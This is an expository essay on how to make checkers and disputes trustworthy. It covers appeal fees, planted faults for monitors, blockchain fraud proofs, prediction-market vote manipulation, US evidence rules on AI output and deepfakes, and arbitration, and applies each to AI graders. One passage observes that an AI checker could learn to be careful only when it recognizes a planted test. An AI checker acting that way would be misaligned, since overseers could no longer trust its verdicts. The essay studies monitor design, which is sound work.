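
A developer who loses nothing by objecting may as well contest every unfavorable result, and the cost of the dispute may then have no limit. Economists have studied how to discourage weak objections without silencing people who have strong ones. They usually propose financial penalties for both bad objections and careless checking.

### Fees that only a wronged party would pay

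People who lose a case often know whether the court got it wrong. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals put this knowledge to use cheaply, because the higher court sits only in the cases that someone appeals. Shavell restated the argument in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996). Suppose that appealing a wrong ruling gains a party W on average, appealing a correct one gains N, preparing the appeal costs c, and the court charges a fee f. Then only wronged parties appeal if

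W > c + f > N

For example, suppose a developer would gain $100,000 from overturning a failed safety review, and an appeal panel reverses 80% of wrong rulings and 10% of correct ones. W is then $80,000 and N is $10,000. If an appeal costs $5,000 to prepare, even a developer who deserved to fail will appeal. A fee of $20,000 raises the cost to $25,000, which only a developer with a real grievance will pay. If 10% of rulings at each level are wrong, parties challenge only that 10%. A chain in which each ruling costs twice as much as the last then has an expected total of only 1.25 times the cost of the first. (If appeals cost so much that even wronged parties stay away, a subsidy can bring them back.)

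The fee works only because the panel can tell correct rulings from wrong ones. If it reversed 55% of wrong rulings and 45% of correct ones, the total cost of an appeal would have to fall between $45,000 and $55,000. If it reversed both equally often, no fee would work. The fee also has to match the stakes. A developer with $1 million at stake gains $100,000 on average by appealing a correct ruling, so a cost of $25,000 won't deter it. An evaluator with $20,000 at stake won't appeal a wrong ruling at that cost, because it would gain only $16,000 on average.

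Edward Schwartz objected that judges might draw conclusions from the appeal itself. If only wronged parties appeal, a judge who knows this could reverse every appealed ruling without reading the file, and then everyone would have a reason to appeal. Shavell replied that appeals judges look only at what happened at trial, and that law teachers thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason to reverse. An overseer could enforce the same restraint on an AI panel by mixing appealed rulings with uncontested ones.

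The threat of an appeal also gives the first judge a reason to be careful. In the basic model of Shavell's *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives*, judges who expect parties to appeal wrong rulings make correct ones, so nobody appeals and the appeals system costs nothing to run. Random monitoring can have a similar effect, but it requires actually reviewing some rulings. The threat of appeal doesn't prevent errors that cost the loser less than an appeal would.

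### Planting faults for the checker to find

Appeals also depend on the losing party to complain. A safety reviewer who approves everything never gives a developer reason to appeal, and the people a bad approval might harm may not know about it. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), by the economist David Rahman, addresses this kind of checker.

Rahman's 2010 working paper begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money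 to know which report will earn his wage.

The payments have to make counting worthwhile. Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth 1, and Ann leaves the till alone with probability μ. In Rahman's formal model, a correct report of no mismatch would pay 1/μ and a correct report of a mismatch would pay 1/(1 − μ). Bob then earns 1 on average by guessing, whichever report he makes. Counting earns him 2, or 1 after subtracting the effort, so he is indifferent between the two, and slightly higher pay makes counting the better choice. The less often Ann tests Bob by taking money, the larger the reward for reporting a mismatch has to be. If she takes money on 5% of nights, the two payments are about 1.05 and 20. If she does so on 1% of nights, the second payment rises to 100.

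Rahman notes that the US Transportation Security Administration has similarly superimposed images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed in images of known quality.

An overseer could do the same with an AI checker. Suppose the overseer plants faults in 5% of the items the checker sees. A checker that approves everything has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of seeing no planted faults in 60 items, so the overseer will expose it about 95% of the time. If only 1% of items are faulty, the same detection rate requires 299 items.

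Exposing a mediocre checker takes longer. Over 60 items, a checker that spots half of all faults has a 78% chance of missing at least one planted fault, but a good checker that spots 90% still has a 26% chance, so a single miss is weak evidence that a checker is mediocre. With 20 planted faults, which takes about 400 items, the good checker finds at least 15 about 99% of the time and the mediocre one about 2%. The overseer also has to penalize false alarms, or the checker can pass by rejecting everything.

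Ann's version of that penalty can punish Bob for a correct report. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann has left it alone, Bob loses his wage for reporting the theft. Rahman's model avoids this because everyone else behaves honestly once the payments are right. In AI oversight, the checker is there to catch real faults, so someone would have to investigate any alarm about an item with no planted fault before docking the checker for it.

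Rahman also acknowledges that the scheme fails if the person who knows about the test tells the monitor. An AI checker might not need to be told, because if planted faults look different from natural ones, it can learn to be careful only when it recognizes a test.

### Deposits, deadlines and a single disputed step

Blockchain developers have built the most complete systems for settling disputes with money at stake. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, every computer repeats every calculation, which makes long calculations very expensive. It is cheaper for one party to do the work elsewhere and post the result with a deposit. Other parties then have a fixed period in which to challenge the result by posting their own deposits. The result stands unless somebody challenges it. If there is a challenge, the two sides narrow their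 disagreement to one step, as in refereed delegation. Ethereum's computers then carry out that step, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, described an early system of this kind, called Truebit. In each round, the party that did the calculation (the solver) posts c evenly spaced checkpoints, and the challenger names the first one that looks wrong. Anyone who misses a deadline loses. A calculation of t steps takes

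log t / log c

rounds, so with ten checkpoints per round, a dispute over a trillion steps ends after 12.

The harder problem was getting anyone to check. If Truebit paid people for checking, they could collect the money without doing it. If it paid only for finding errors, they would stop checking once solvers became honest, and solvers could then cheat again. This is a form of the verifier's dilemma, in which checking is worth the effort only if there are errors to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to rely on volunteers.

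Their solution resembles Ann's. About once in every thousand tasks, at random, Truebit makes the solver publish a wrong answer, and whoever catches it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to make checking worthwhile. But a solver could then deliberately publish a wrong answer and challenge it under another name, so deposits have to be larger than the expected jackpot. The designers estimated that customers would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, or $50 to $500 on a $10 calculation. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposed replacing the jackpots with several solvers who each have to submit an answer, so none of them can stay idle.

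Deposits alone don't prevent delay. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there, originally settled disputes one pair of parties at a time. A party that lost a challenge forfeited its deposit and could not take part in others. But an attacker with many identities could make them challenge one another and lose as slowly as possible. With N deposits, the attacker could cause a delay of about 2N challenge periods, each of which could last a week. Arbitrum therefore had to restrict challenges to a list of approved parties.

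*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement protocol that anyone can join. Parties commit to the whole history of the calculation as well as its result, which leaves only one correct move at each stage. If one honest party drops out, anyone else can therefore continue the same defense. The dispute is between claims instead of people, and all false claims can be challenged at once. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the correct claim wins within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker posts. Another protocol, Cartesi, eliminates claims in a tournament. The table gives the longest delay under the simplest version of each protocol, assuming one-week challenge periods.

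| Deposits the attacker posts | Arbitrum's original protocol | Cartesi | BoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 16 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 100 | About 200 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | About 2,000 weeks | 11 weeks | 2 weeks |

BoLD achieves its speed at the expense of defenders' transaction costs, which grow in proportion to the number of false claims. Under Cartesi, these costs grow only with the logarithm of that number. BoLD's proof requires that at least one honest party take part and that Ethereum eventually process every move correctly.

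BoLD has been running on Arbitrum's main network since February 2025. Arbitrum's documentation recommends a deposit of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to post a result, worth about $9 million at the prices it uses, and further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH as the dispute narrows. With these amounts, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every $1 the defenders spend. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer but would require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. The defenders get their money back if they win, but they have to put it up first. An attacker with $65 million could force them to raise about $10 million, so Arbitrum lets strangers pool their deposits.

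An attacker could also pay to keep the defenders' moves off Ethereum until time runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimated that a successful false claim could be worth about $10 billion. The defenders need to post at most about 60 moves in a week, and Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks of transactions in that time.

Arbitrum hasn't solved the verifier's dilemma either. Its documentation says honest parties may leave checking to others, and suggests that future versions could reward parties for passing attention tests. *Looking for Attention* (2025) develops random tests of this kind.

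Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, applied the same kind of dispute to machine learning. Two companies train the same model from the same instructions and report different results. A referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each level of detail, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to settle the dispute.

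Verde first had to ensure that honest companies would get the same results. Different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so two correct training runs can produce different models. Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same on every chip. It slowed a Llama model with a billion parameters by about 60% on a powerful chip, and made training on a weaker one take nearly five times as long. The alternative, a cryptographic proof, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself.

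If both companies are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. Verde also has no payment system yet, though it suggests BoLD as a model. Within those limits, a method like this could settle whether a company ran the grading model it claimed to use on the transcripts it was given, but not whether the grader's verdicts were right.

### When the rulings can be challenged too

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a system of deposits for tasks that don't reduce to a calculation, including the evaluation of AI models. A solver posts a result, the evidence for it and a deposit. If someone challenges the result, the network picks one or more verifiers, who have also posted deposits, to rule on it. If someone challenges that ruling, new verifiers rule on the first ones. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a full challenge period.

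The developers' central condition is

B > F/P

where B is the deposit at risk, F is the cost of making a challenge, and P is the estimated probability of an error. If a challenge costs $50 and there is a 5% chance of an error, the deposit has to be more than $1,000. A challenger would then win more than $50 on average, enough to cover the cost. If challengers also have to risk $1,000 of their own, the solver's deposit has to exceed $20,000. Shi and Joo conclude that cheating never pays and that correct results are a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone.

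This argument depends on what P means. Shi and Joo define it as the probability that an error exists, but they also use it for the chance that someone challenges a wrong result and for the chance of detecting an error. A challenger collects the deposit only if the verifiers uphold the challenge, so the incentive to challenge depends on how likely they are to do so. Suppose the deposit is $1,000, a challenge costs $50, and the verifiers wrongly uphold 30% of challenges to correct results. Challenging a correct result then earns $250 on average. If the same verifiers recognize a certain subtle error only 4% of the time, challenging it loses $10 on average.

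Further rounds help only if later verifiers are better judges. A verifier who loses money if the next ruling goes the other way has reason to rule as they expect the next verifier to rule, whether or not that is correct. If all the verifiers expect one another to favor the same wrong answer, the safest choice for each is to rule for it, so this shared mistake may be a Nash equilibrium even if honest ruling is one too.

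Shi and Joo avoid this problem by assuming that at least one participant "can detect and demonstrate the error at finite cost." But an error can be demonstrated only if whoever has the last word can recognize it. The paper suggests that difficult disputes could move up to a "higher-security layer," much as Arbitrum's disputes end on Ethereum. Ethereum can carry out the disputed step itself, but no layer can do that for a disagreement about whether advice to a landlord was harmful. The condition is useful for working out when people will bother to challenge a result, but Shi and Joo assume, without proving, that the truth will win if they do.

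Shi and Joo recognize some of these limits. They restrict the protocol to tasks where people can demonstrate errors at a reasonable cost, and ask for a diverse set of verifiers and shared standards for ambiguous cases. They also accept that challengers may lose interest when errors seem unlikely. If deposits work so well that the chance of an error falls from 5% to 0.1%, the required deposit in the $50 example rises from $1,000 to $50,000. They propose paying some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit.

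A chain of paid checkers faces an even worse problem if the checkers take bribes. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which each checker investigates the previous checker's accusation. The checkers care only about money, and each can offer to hide what they find in return for a bribe. Suppose a checker earns $100 for an accusation, and the next checker catches invented accusations half the time. The fine for inventing one has to be at least $200, or checkers will make accusations without investigating. But a checker facing a $200 fine would pay up to $200 to avoid it, so the next checker needs a reward of at least $200 to refuse the bribe. The required reward doubles in this way at each level, and after ten levels it is over $100,000.

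Strulovici proves that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in a bribe-free chain of this kind will investigate honestly. So some monitors must have reasons other than money to behave well. For an AI checker, those reasons would have to come from its training. The checker has no money of its own to lose, so a deposit can only put pressure on the company that runs it.

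Raising the deposit at each round does keep disputes short. Suppose each side has to put up $1,000 for the first escalation and twice as much for each one after that. Ten escalations cost each side

$1,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = $1,023,000

and 20 would cost more than $1 billion. However, a party with $100,000 can afford only six, for a total of $63,000, because the seventh would bring its bill to $127,000. An opponent with just over $1 million can keep going, and wins by default at the seventh round whether or not it is right. Outside backers might lend the poorer party money if its case is strong, since they could share the winnings. They would do so only if they expected the final ruling to be correct.

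### A vote on what happened

Shi and Joo cite Polymarket and UMA as forerunners of their protocol. Polymarket is a site where people bet on real events, and it relies on UMA to settle unclear outcomes. Someone proposes an outcome, and others can challenge it. Holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the dispute, and those with more tokens get more votes. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*, challengers usually have two hours to act, a vote takes about two days, and each side's deposit is often around $750.

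In March 2025, this system settled about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's proposed mineral deal. It resolved the market to "yes" although nobody had confirmed a deal. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relayed an allegation that one person had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. Someone with that share needs only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reported that Polymarket acknowledged the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

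The deposits worked as intended in this case, because somebody challenged the result. The process failed at the final vote, where a voter with a large bet could gain far more from a false ruling than either side had deposited. It isn't known whether the person behind the three accounts had such a bet, but *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found other UMA voters with bets in the markets they were ruling on. A lawsuit covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that the process is open to manipulation. UMA can take tokens from people who vote for the wrong outcome, but the vote itself decides which outcome counts as wrong.

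## How evidence law limits disputes about reliability

UMA's voters can have a financial stake in the questions they decide. A US federal judge with a financial interest in a case has to step aside, so courts don't need deposits to keep the judge honest. But courts do have to keep disputes about reliability from multiplying. Lawyers call a dispute over a side issue satellite litigation, and it can take longer than the main case. For example, a lawyer might want to call five witnesses to prove that a sixth once lied on a job application. Federal courts keep such disputes short with a few rules about who decides, how sure they must be, and when the loser may challenge the decision.

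A single disputed method can show how these rules work together. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, mentions a machine-learning program that measures how similar two works of art are. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying one of her paintings. Her expert witness, a computer scientist, ran such a program on the painting and the poster and got a similarity score of 94 out of 100. The expert plans to testify that pictures made independently almost never score above 80. The company objects that the program is unreliable because its developers trained it on photographs and the painting is abstract.

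### Who decides, and how sure they must be

When a jury has to decide whether a company copied a painting, the judge decides what the jurors may hear. Under Rule 104(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified or evidence is admissible. In doing so, the judge doesn't have to follow the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, which protect confidential communications such as conversations with a lawyer.

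This exemption prevents a regress. Suppose the company supports its objection with an article by a researcher who won't be at the trial. The article is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, and jurors usually can't hear hearsay. If the same restriction applied to the judge, the company would first have to prove that the article was admissible, and the painter could object to whatever it used as proof. Instead, the judge reads the article and decides how much weight it deserves.

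The Supreme Court set the threshold for these rulings in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). The party offering the evidence must show the judge that the facts needed to admit it are more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In that case, prosecutors wanted to use one man's recorded remarks about a "friend" against Bourjaily, which they could do only if the two men were conspiring. The Court let the judge consider the remarks themselves as evidence of the conspiracy. This is partly circular, and under a 1997 amendment, judges must still consider such remarks but can't find a conspiracy based on them alone.

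The threshold applies to the judge's confidence that the method is reliable, not to the method's accuracy. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the art program is reliable, the jurors hear its score but aren't told about the judge's 40% doubt. The two sides also don't have to settle exactly how reliable the program is. If the painter puts its error rate at 2%, the company puts it at 8%, and the judge would accept either, the judge doesn't have to decide which figure is right.

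Rule 104(b) sets a lower threshold for facts that determine whether evidence is relevant. The painter has to show that the company had a chance to see her work, and she has an email in which a gallery sent the company's designer a photo of the painting. The email is relevant only if the designer opened it. If a jury could reasonably find that the designer did, the judge has to let the jurors decide, even if the judge personally doubts it.

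This reading comes from *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Prosecutors had charged Huddleston with selling stolen videotapes and wanted to show that he had also sold suspiciously cheap televisions, which was relevant only if the televisions were stolen too. The Supreme Court held that the judge could admit this evidence without being convinced that the televisions were stolen, as long as a reasonable jury could find that they were.

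Because there are two thresholds, parties can dispute which one applies. According to Furman, some judges have wrongly treated admissibility requirements as mere conditions of relevance and applied the lower threshold to them. Others have held hearings on conditions that are "virtually pointless to litigate." In May 2026, Furman's committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on changes to both parts of the rule. Rule 104(a) would state the preponderance standard, which currently comes from case law. Rule 104(b) would drop the idea of conditional relevance, on the grounds that all relevance depends on some condition. A party offering any evidence would only have to show that jurors could reasonably find that it makes some important fact more or less likely. The judge could decide this from common knowledge, without a hearing.

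### Testing the method and questioning the expert

Under Rule 702, the painter has to show that it is more likely than not that her expert's testimony will help the jurors, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to this case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges questions to ask about a scientific method: whether researchers can test it and have done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert and let judges choose which of these questions matter in a given case.

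The judge can answer most of these questions without knowing whether the poster is a copy. Suppose the program's developers tested it on 1,000 pairs of photographs and 40 pairs of abstract paintings. It was wrong about 20 of the photograph pairs, or 2%, and six of the painting pairs, or 15%. The judge might let the expert report the score of 94 but not claim that independent pictures almost never score above 80, because that claim is based on the photograph tests. The judge usually rules after one round of written arguments and, if the judge wants one, a hearing before trial.

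Judges have sometimes avoided ruling on reliability by letting jurors decide how much an expert's doubtful methods mattered. So many did this that the committee added the preponderance standard to the text of Rule 702 in 2023. Once a method passes, the company can still attack it before the jury by cross-examining the expert or calling its own expert, but this happens within the trial's schedule.

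The company may attack the expert herself instead. Suppose it has heard that she exaggerated her results in a grant application ten years ago. Its lawyer may ask her about this on cross-examination if the judge thinks it bears on her honesty. If she denies it, Rule 608(b) bars the company from calling a former colleague to prove it. If the colleague could testify, the painter could attack the colleague's honesty in turn, and the jurors might spend days on a grant application that has nothing to do with the poster. The drawback is that an expert who lies about her past may get away with it.

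Rule 608(b) covers only conduct that a party uses to attack or support a witness's general character for truthfulness. So the company may introduce documents showing that the expert owns shares in the firm that sells the program, because that ownership suggests bias in this case.

Rule 403 is broader and lets the judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of confusing the jurors, wasting time or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. For example, the company might try to spend a day showing jurors how other image programs mistook dogs for muffins. Those mistakes have some bearing on whether people should trust image programs in general, but very little on whether this one was right about this poster. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defense demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing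 connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

### One appeal, at the end

A party that loses a ruling on an expert usually can't appeal until the case is over. If a trial produced ten disputed rulings and each appeal took nine months, appealing them one after another would add seven and a half years. A single appeal at the end could cover all ten in nine months. Often nobody appeals, because the parties settle or the side that lost the ruling wins the case.

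When an appeal goes ahead, the higher court largely defers to the trial judge. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs. The trial judge excluded his experts, who relied partly on studies of baby mice given huge doses. An appeals court reviewed that decision strictly and reversed it. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, whether the judge let the expert testify or not. Even then, the judgment stands if the mistake made no real difference to the case.

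Deference discourages parties with weak objections from appealing. In Shavell's terms, it reduces what a party can expect to gain by appealing, much as a fee would, but it also discourages parties with good objections. It also allows inconsistency, since one judge could admit the art program, another could exclude it on the same evidence, and an appeals court could uphold both rulings.

Restricting appeals can also let mistakes persist. In *Luce v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must testify before challenging a ruling that lets prosecutors bring up earlier convictions. Many defendants don't testify because of such rulings, so few can appeal them. Furman reports that many courts misapplied the test for admitting these convictions, and that the shortage of appeals made the problem worse. The committee's solution was to make the test stricter rather than make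 it easier to appeal.

### How well judges screen experts

With so little review, a lot depends on the first judge's skill. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges. Most supported the screening role that *Daubert* gave them, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

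Kovera and McAuliff (2000) ran an experiment with 144 Florida judges. Each read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to present a psychological study. Some judges were given a sound study and others one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review significantly affected whether the judges would admit the study.

Both studies used state judges and are about 25 years old, so federal judges today may do better. Federal judges did become stricter after *Daubert*. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) compared surveys in which judges described their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. In 1991, 25% had excluded or limited some of that testimony, compared with 41% in 1998. This is an improvement only if judges excluded the right testimony, which the surveys couldn't show because nobody knew which experts had been right.

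Suppose 70 of every 100 methods that parties offer are sound. A judge who admits 80% of the sound methods and 60% of the unsound ones lets in 56 sound and 18 unsound methods. About 76% of the admitted methods are sound, compared with 70% if the judge had admitted everything. A judge who admits 90% of the sound methods and 20% of the unsound ones raises the figure to 91%. Both judges hold the same number of hearings, so the rules limit the cost of the dispute equally well in either case.

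### When the witness is a program

Suppose the painter drops her expert and instead has her assistant, who knows nothing about how the program works, testify that he uploaded two images and got a score of 94. Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover a score offered without an expert. Furman's committee worried that parties could use this gap to avoid scrutiny.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules originally proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold "machine-generated" evidence to the standards of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

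Comments on the rule were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought it was timely, because parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem to fix yet. LexVisio (2026) reported that the American Bar Association considered the rule redundant, and that some critics predicted excessive satellite litigation. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a legal advocacy group, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Many people also thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted separate standards for machines, but then the art program would face one test if an expert presented its score and another if the assistant did.

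In May 2026 the committee settled on a compromise over the hardest question, whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to vouch for it. Under the redraft, the painter would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the program reliably produced the score. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The painter would also have to tell the company in advance that she planned to use the score. If a program's reliability were beyond reasonable dispute, the judge could accept it without this process.

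Under the redraft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data were representative of the case at hand, whether anyone has tested the program in similar circumstances, whether any of the testers were independent of the developer, and whether the other side can reproduce the result. These are sensible questions, but the parties could argue over each of them, so critics might expect more satellite litigation. The rule would limit the argument by having one judge hear it before trial and by making the painter lose if she can't answer well enough.

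The note also says that judges should usually exclude the output of programs whose results nobody can explain, but that a party can overcome this by showing how developers trained the program and that it rarely errs. The version in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (December 2025) did not mention an expert for this showing. The May 2026 version says that the explanation of the training should come "through an expert." AI graders such as the one OpenAI used on the landlord exchange would probably fall into this category of programs, so the case for them would depend heavily on their measured error rates.

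An expert who satisfies the judge doesn't have to appear before the jury, so the jurors might see a score of 94 with nobody for the company to cross-examine. The note suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes. The company could still call its own expert or show that the program had given inconsistent results, which might be easy with a language model. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, judged the same response about melatonin differently depending on how many rules it had to apply. Lawyers could also question a language model directly, as Barnes and Christiano proposed for AI debaters, but its answers might not reflect how it reached its original verdict.

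The committee chose not to publish the redraft for further comment until technology experts and lawyers had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

### Who has to raise the first doubt

Deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, raise the question of whether evidence is genuine. The painter admits that her similarity score came from a program, so that dispute is about whether the program is reliable. But if she offers a video of the company's designer photographing her painting, the company may say that the video is fake. Under Rule 901, she normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the video genuine, such as testimony from someone who was there.

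That is a low bar when anyone can fake a video cheaply. But a rule that made parties prove every video genuine would invite objections to all of them. If a case involved 200 videos and a forensic examination of each cost $5,000, the company could impose $1 million in costs merely by alleging that every video was a deepfake.

The committee's draft Rule 901(c) would require the objector to present evidence first. The company would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had used generative AI to fabricate all or part of the video. Only then would the painter have to convince the judge that the video was more likely than not genuine.

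| Situation | Who has to show something | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video, current rule | The party offering it | A reasonable jury could find it genuine |
| Deepfake claim, first step of the draft | The party objecting | A reasonable person could find it fabricated |
| Deepfake claim, second step of the draft | The party offering it | It is more likely genuine than not |
| AI output under draft Rule 707 | The party offering it | It is more likely reliable than not |

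The first step works like Shavell's fee, except that the objector must present evidence instead of paying money. A rich company can't get an inquiry just by spending more, although money does help it find evidence. Under the draft, a general warning that anything could be fake doesn't count as evidence. The court in *Peterson* took the same approach to the text messages.

However, the first step could protect the best fakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Meta had warned courts that it could become hard to tell whether recordings are genuine. If a fake leaves no trace that an expert can find, an honest objector may have nothing to show the judge unless there is other evidence, such as phone records placing the designer in another city.

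Courts have already disagreed about who should bear this burden. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake because it was insufficiently authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the decision would make parties disprove fakery every time. A federal court in Virginia accepted a video on a witness's word despite a credible claim that it was fake. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, said Rule 901(c) would have changed both results.

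A survey went to every federal trial judge, and 45% replied. Of those 931 judges, only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering one, so many judges would apply the draft's first step without a new rule. The survey counted only challenges, so it would have missed any fakes that nobody questioned.

The Justice Department argued that existing rules were adequate. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has taken a similar view since 2020, according to Starling Lab (2026). Some committee members also thought the draft was premature. One member raised the hypothetical case of a defendant surprising prosecutors at trial with a fake video of their main witness. The reporter answered that the draft would give prosecutors more protection than they have now.

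The committee decided to keep the draft ready in case it was needed. It arranged to discuss both AI rules with outside experts at its meeting in Boston on October 15, 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* described the event as a symposium on whether either rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that judiciary officials have been "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee, which would have to approve publication of a new draft, next meets on January 5, 2027.

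### What AI overseers could copy

Two AI companies that test each other's models could adopt much of this procedure. Before running any tests, they could name one person to rule on objections to the grading model and let that person read anything either side submits. They could require whoever relies on the grader to show that it is probably reliable for the type of question at issue. They could also hold one hearing before anyone sees the scores. Courts usually can't do this, because the other side knows an expert's conclusions before it objects to them. Such a hearing in the landlord case would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to argue about the grader without knowing whose model it would favor.

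The threshold shouldn't necessarily be 50%. Suppose that relying on an unreliable checker would cost L, and discarding a reliable one would cost M. Relying on the checker is the better choice when the probability that it is reliable exceeds

L / (L + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in court. If wrongly trusting a safety grader would be nine times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the threshold rises to 90%. The parties could still argue about L and M, but they can settle them in advance.

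Overseers may also want rulings to cover more than one case. A trial judge's decision about the art program doesn't bind the next judge, so lawyers can raise the same argument again in another courtroom. An AI grader may score thousands of transcripts in a week, and a separate hearing on each would cost far more than the grading. One ruling could instead cover every transcript of a given kind until the developer changes the grader, though a mistaken ruling would then affect all of them.

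The judge's authority is harder to copy. People obey a federal judge's ruling on an expert because the law gives the judge the power to make it, not because anyone has measured how often the judge is right. Even a party who could prove that a judge misunderstands error rates would not be entitled to a different judge, which is part of why the ruling ends the argument. A person an AI company hires to rule on its grader has no such power, so an outside evaluator who doubts that person's competence or independence can refuse to accept the result. To get a ruling that binds them both, the company and the evaluator would have to agree beforehand on who makes it.

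## How arbitration decides who has the last word

Suppose an AI developer hires an outside evaluator to test a new model, and their contract sends any dispute to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides. The evaluator's grader fails the model. The developer claims the whole contract is void because the evaluator lied about its independence to win the work. If it is void, the arbitration clause seems to be void too, which would leave the arbitrator with no power to decide anything, including whether the contract is void.

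A judge's power to decide what evidence jurors may hear comes from the law, but an arbitrator's power comes only from the parties' agreement. Anyone who denies the agreement can therefore also deny the arbitrator's right to rule on that denial. Companies have raised this objection for decades, and the law addresses it in detail.

### Ruling on one's own power

If only a court could answer the developer, either side could halt any arbitration by alleging fraud. But if the arbitrator could answer, an arbitrator who found the contract void would seem to have no authority to make that finding.

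Article 16 of UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration* deals with both problems. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for trade law, and more than 80 countries have based their arbitration laws on the Model Law. Under the principle of competence-competence, a tribunal (one arbitrator or a panel) may rule on its own jurisdiction, even if a party says that no valid arbitration agreement exists. Under the principle of separability, the arbitration clause counts as a separate agreement from the contract that contains it. The arbitrator can therefore find that the evaluator got the contract by fraud and still keep jurisdiction. To escape arbitration, the developer would need an objection to the clause itself, such as a forged signature.

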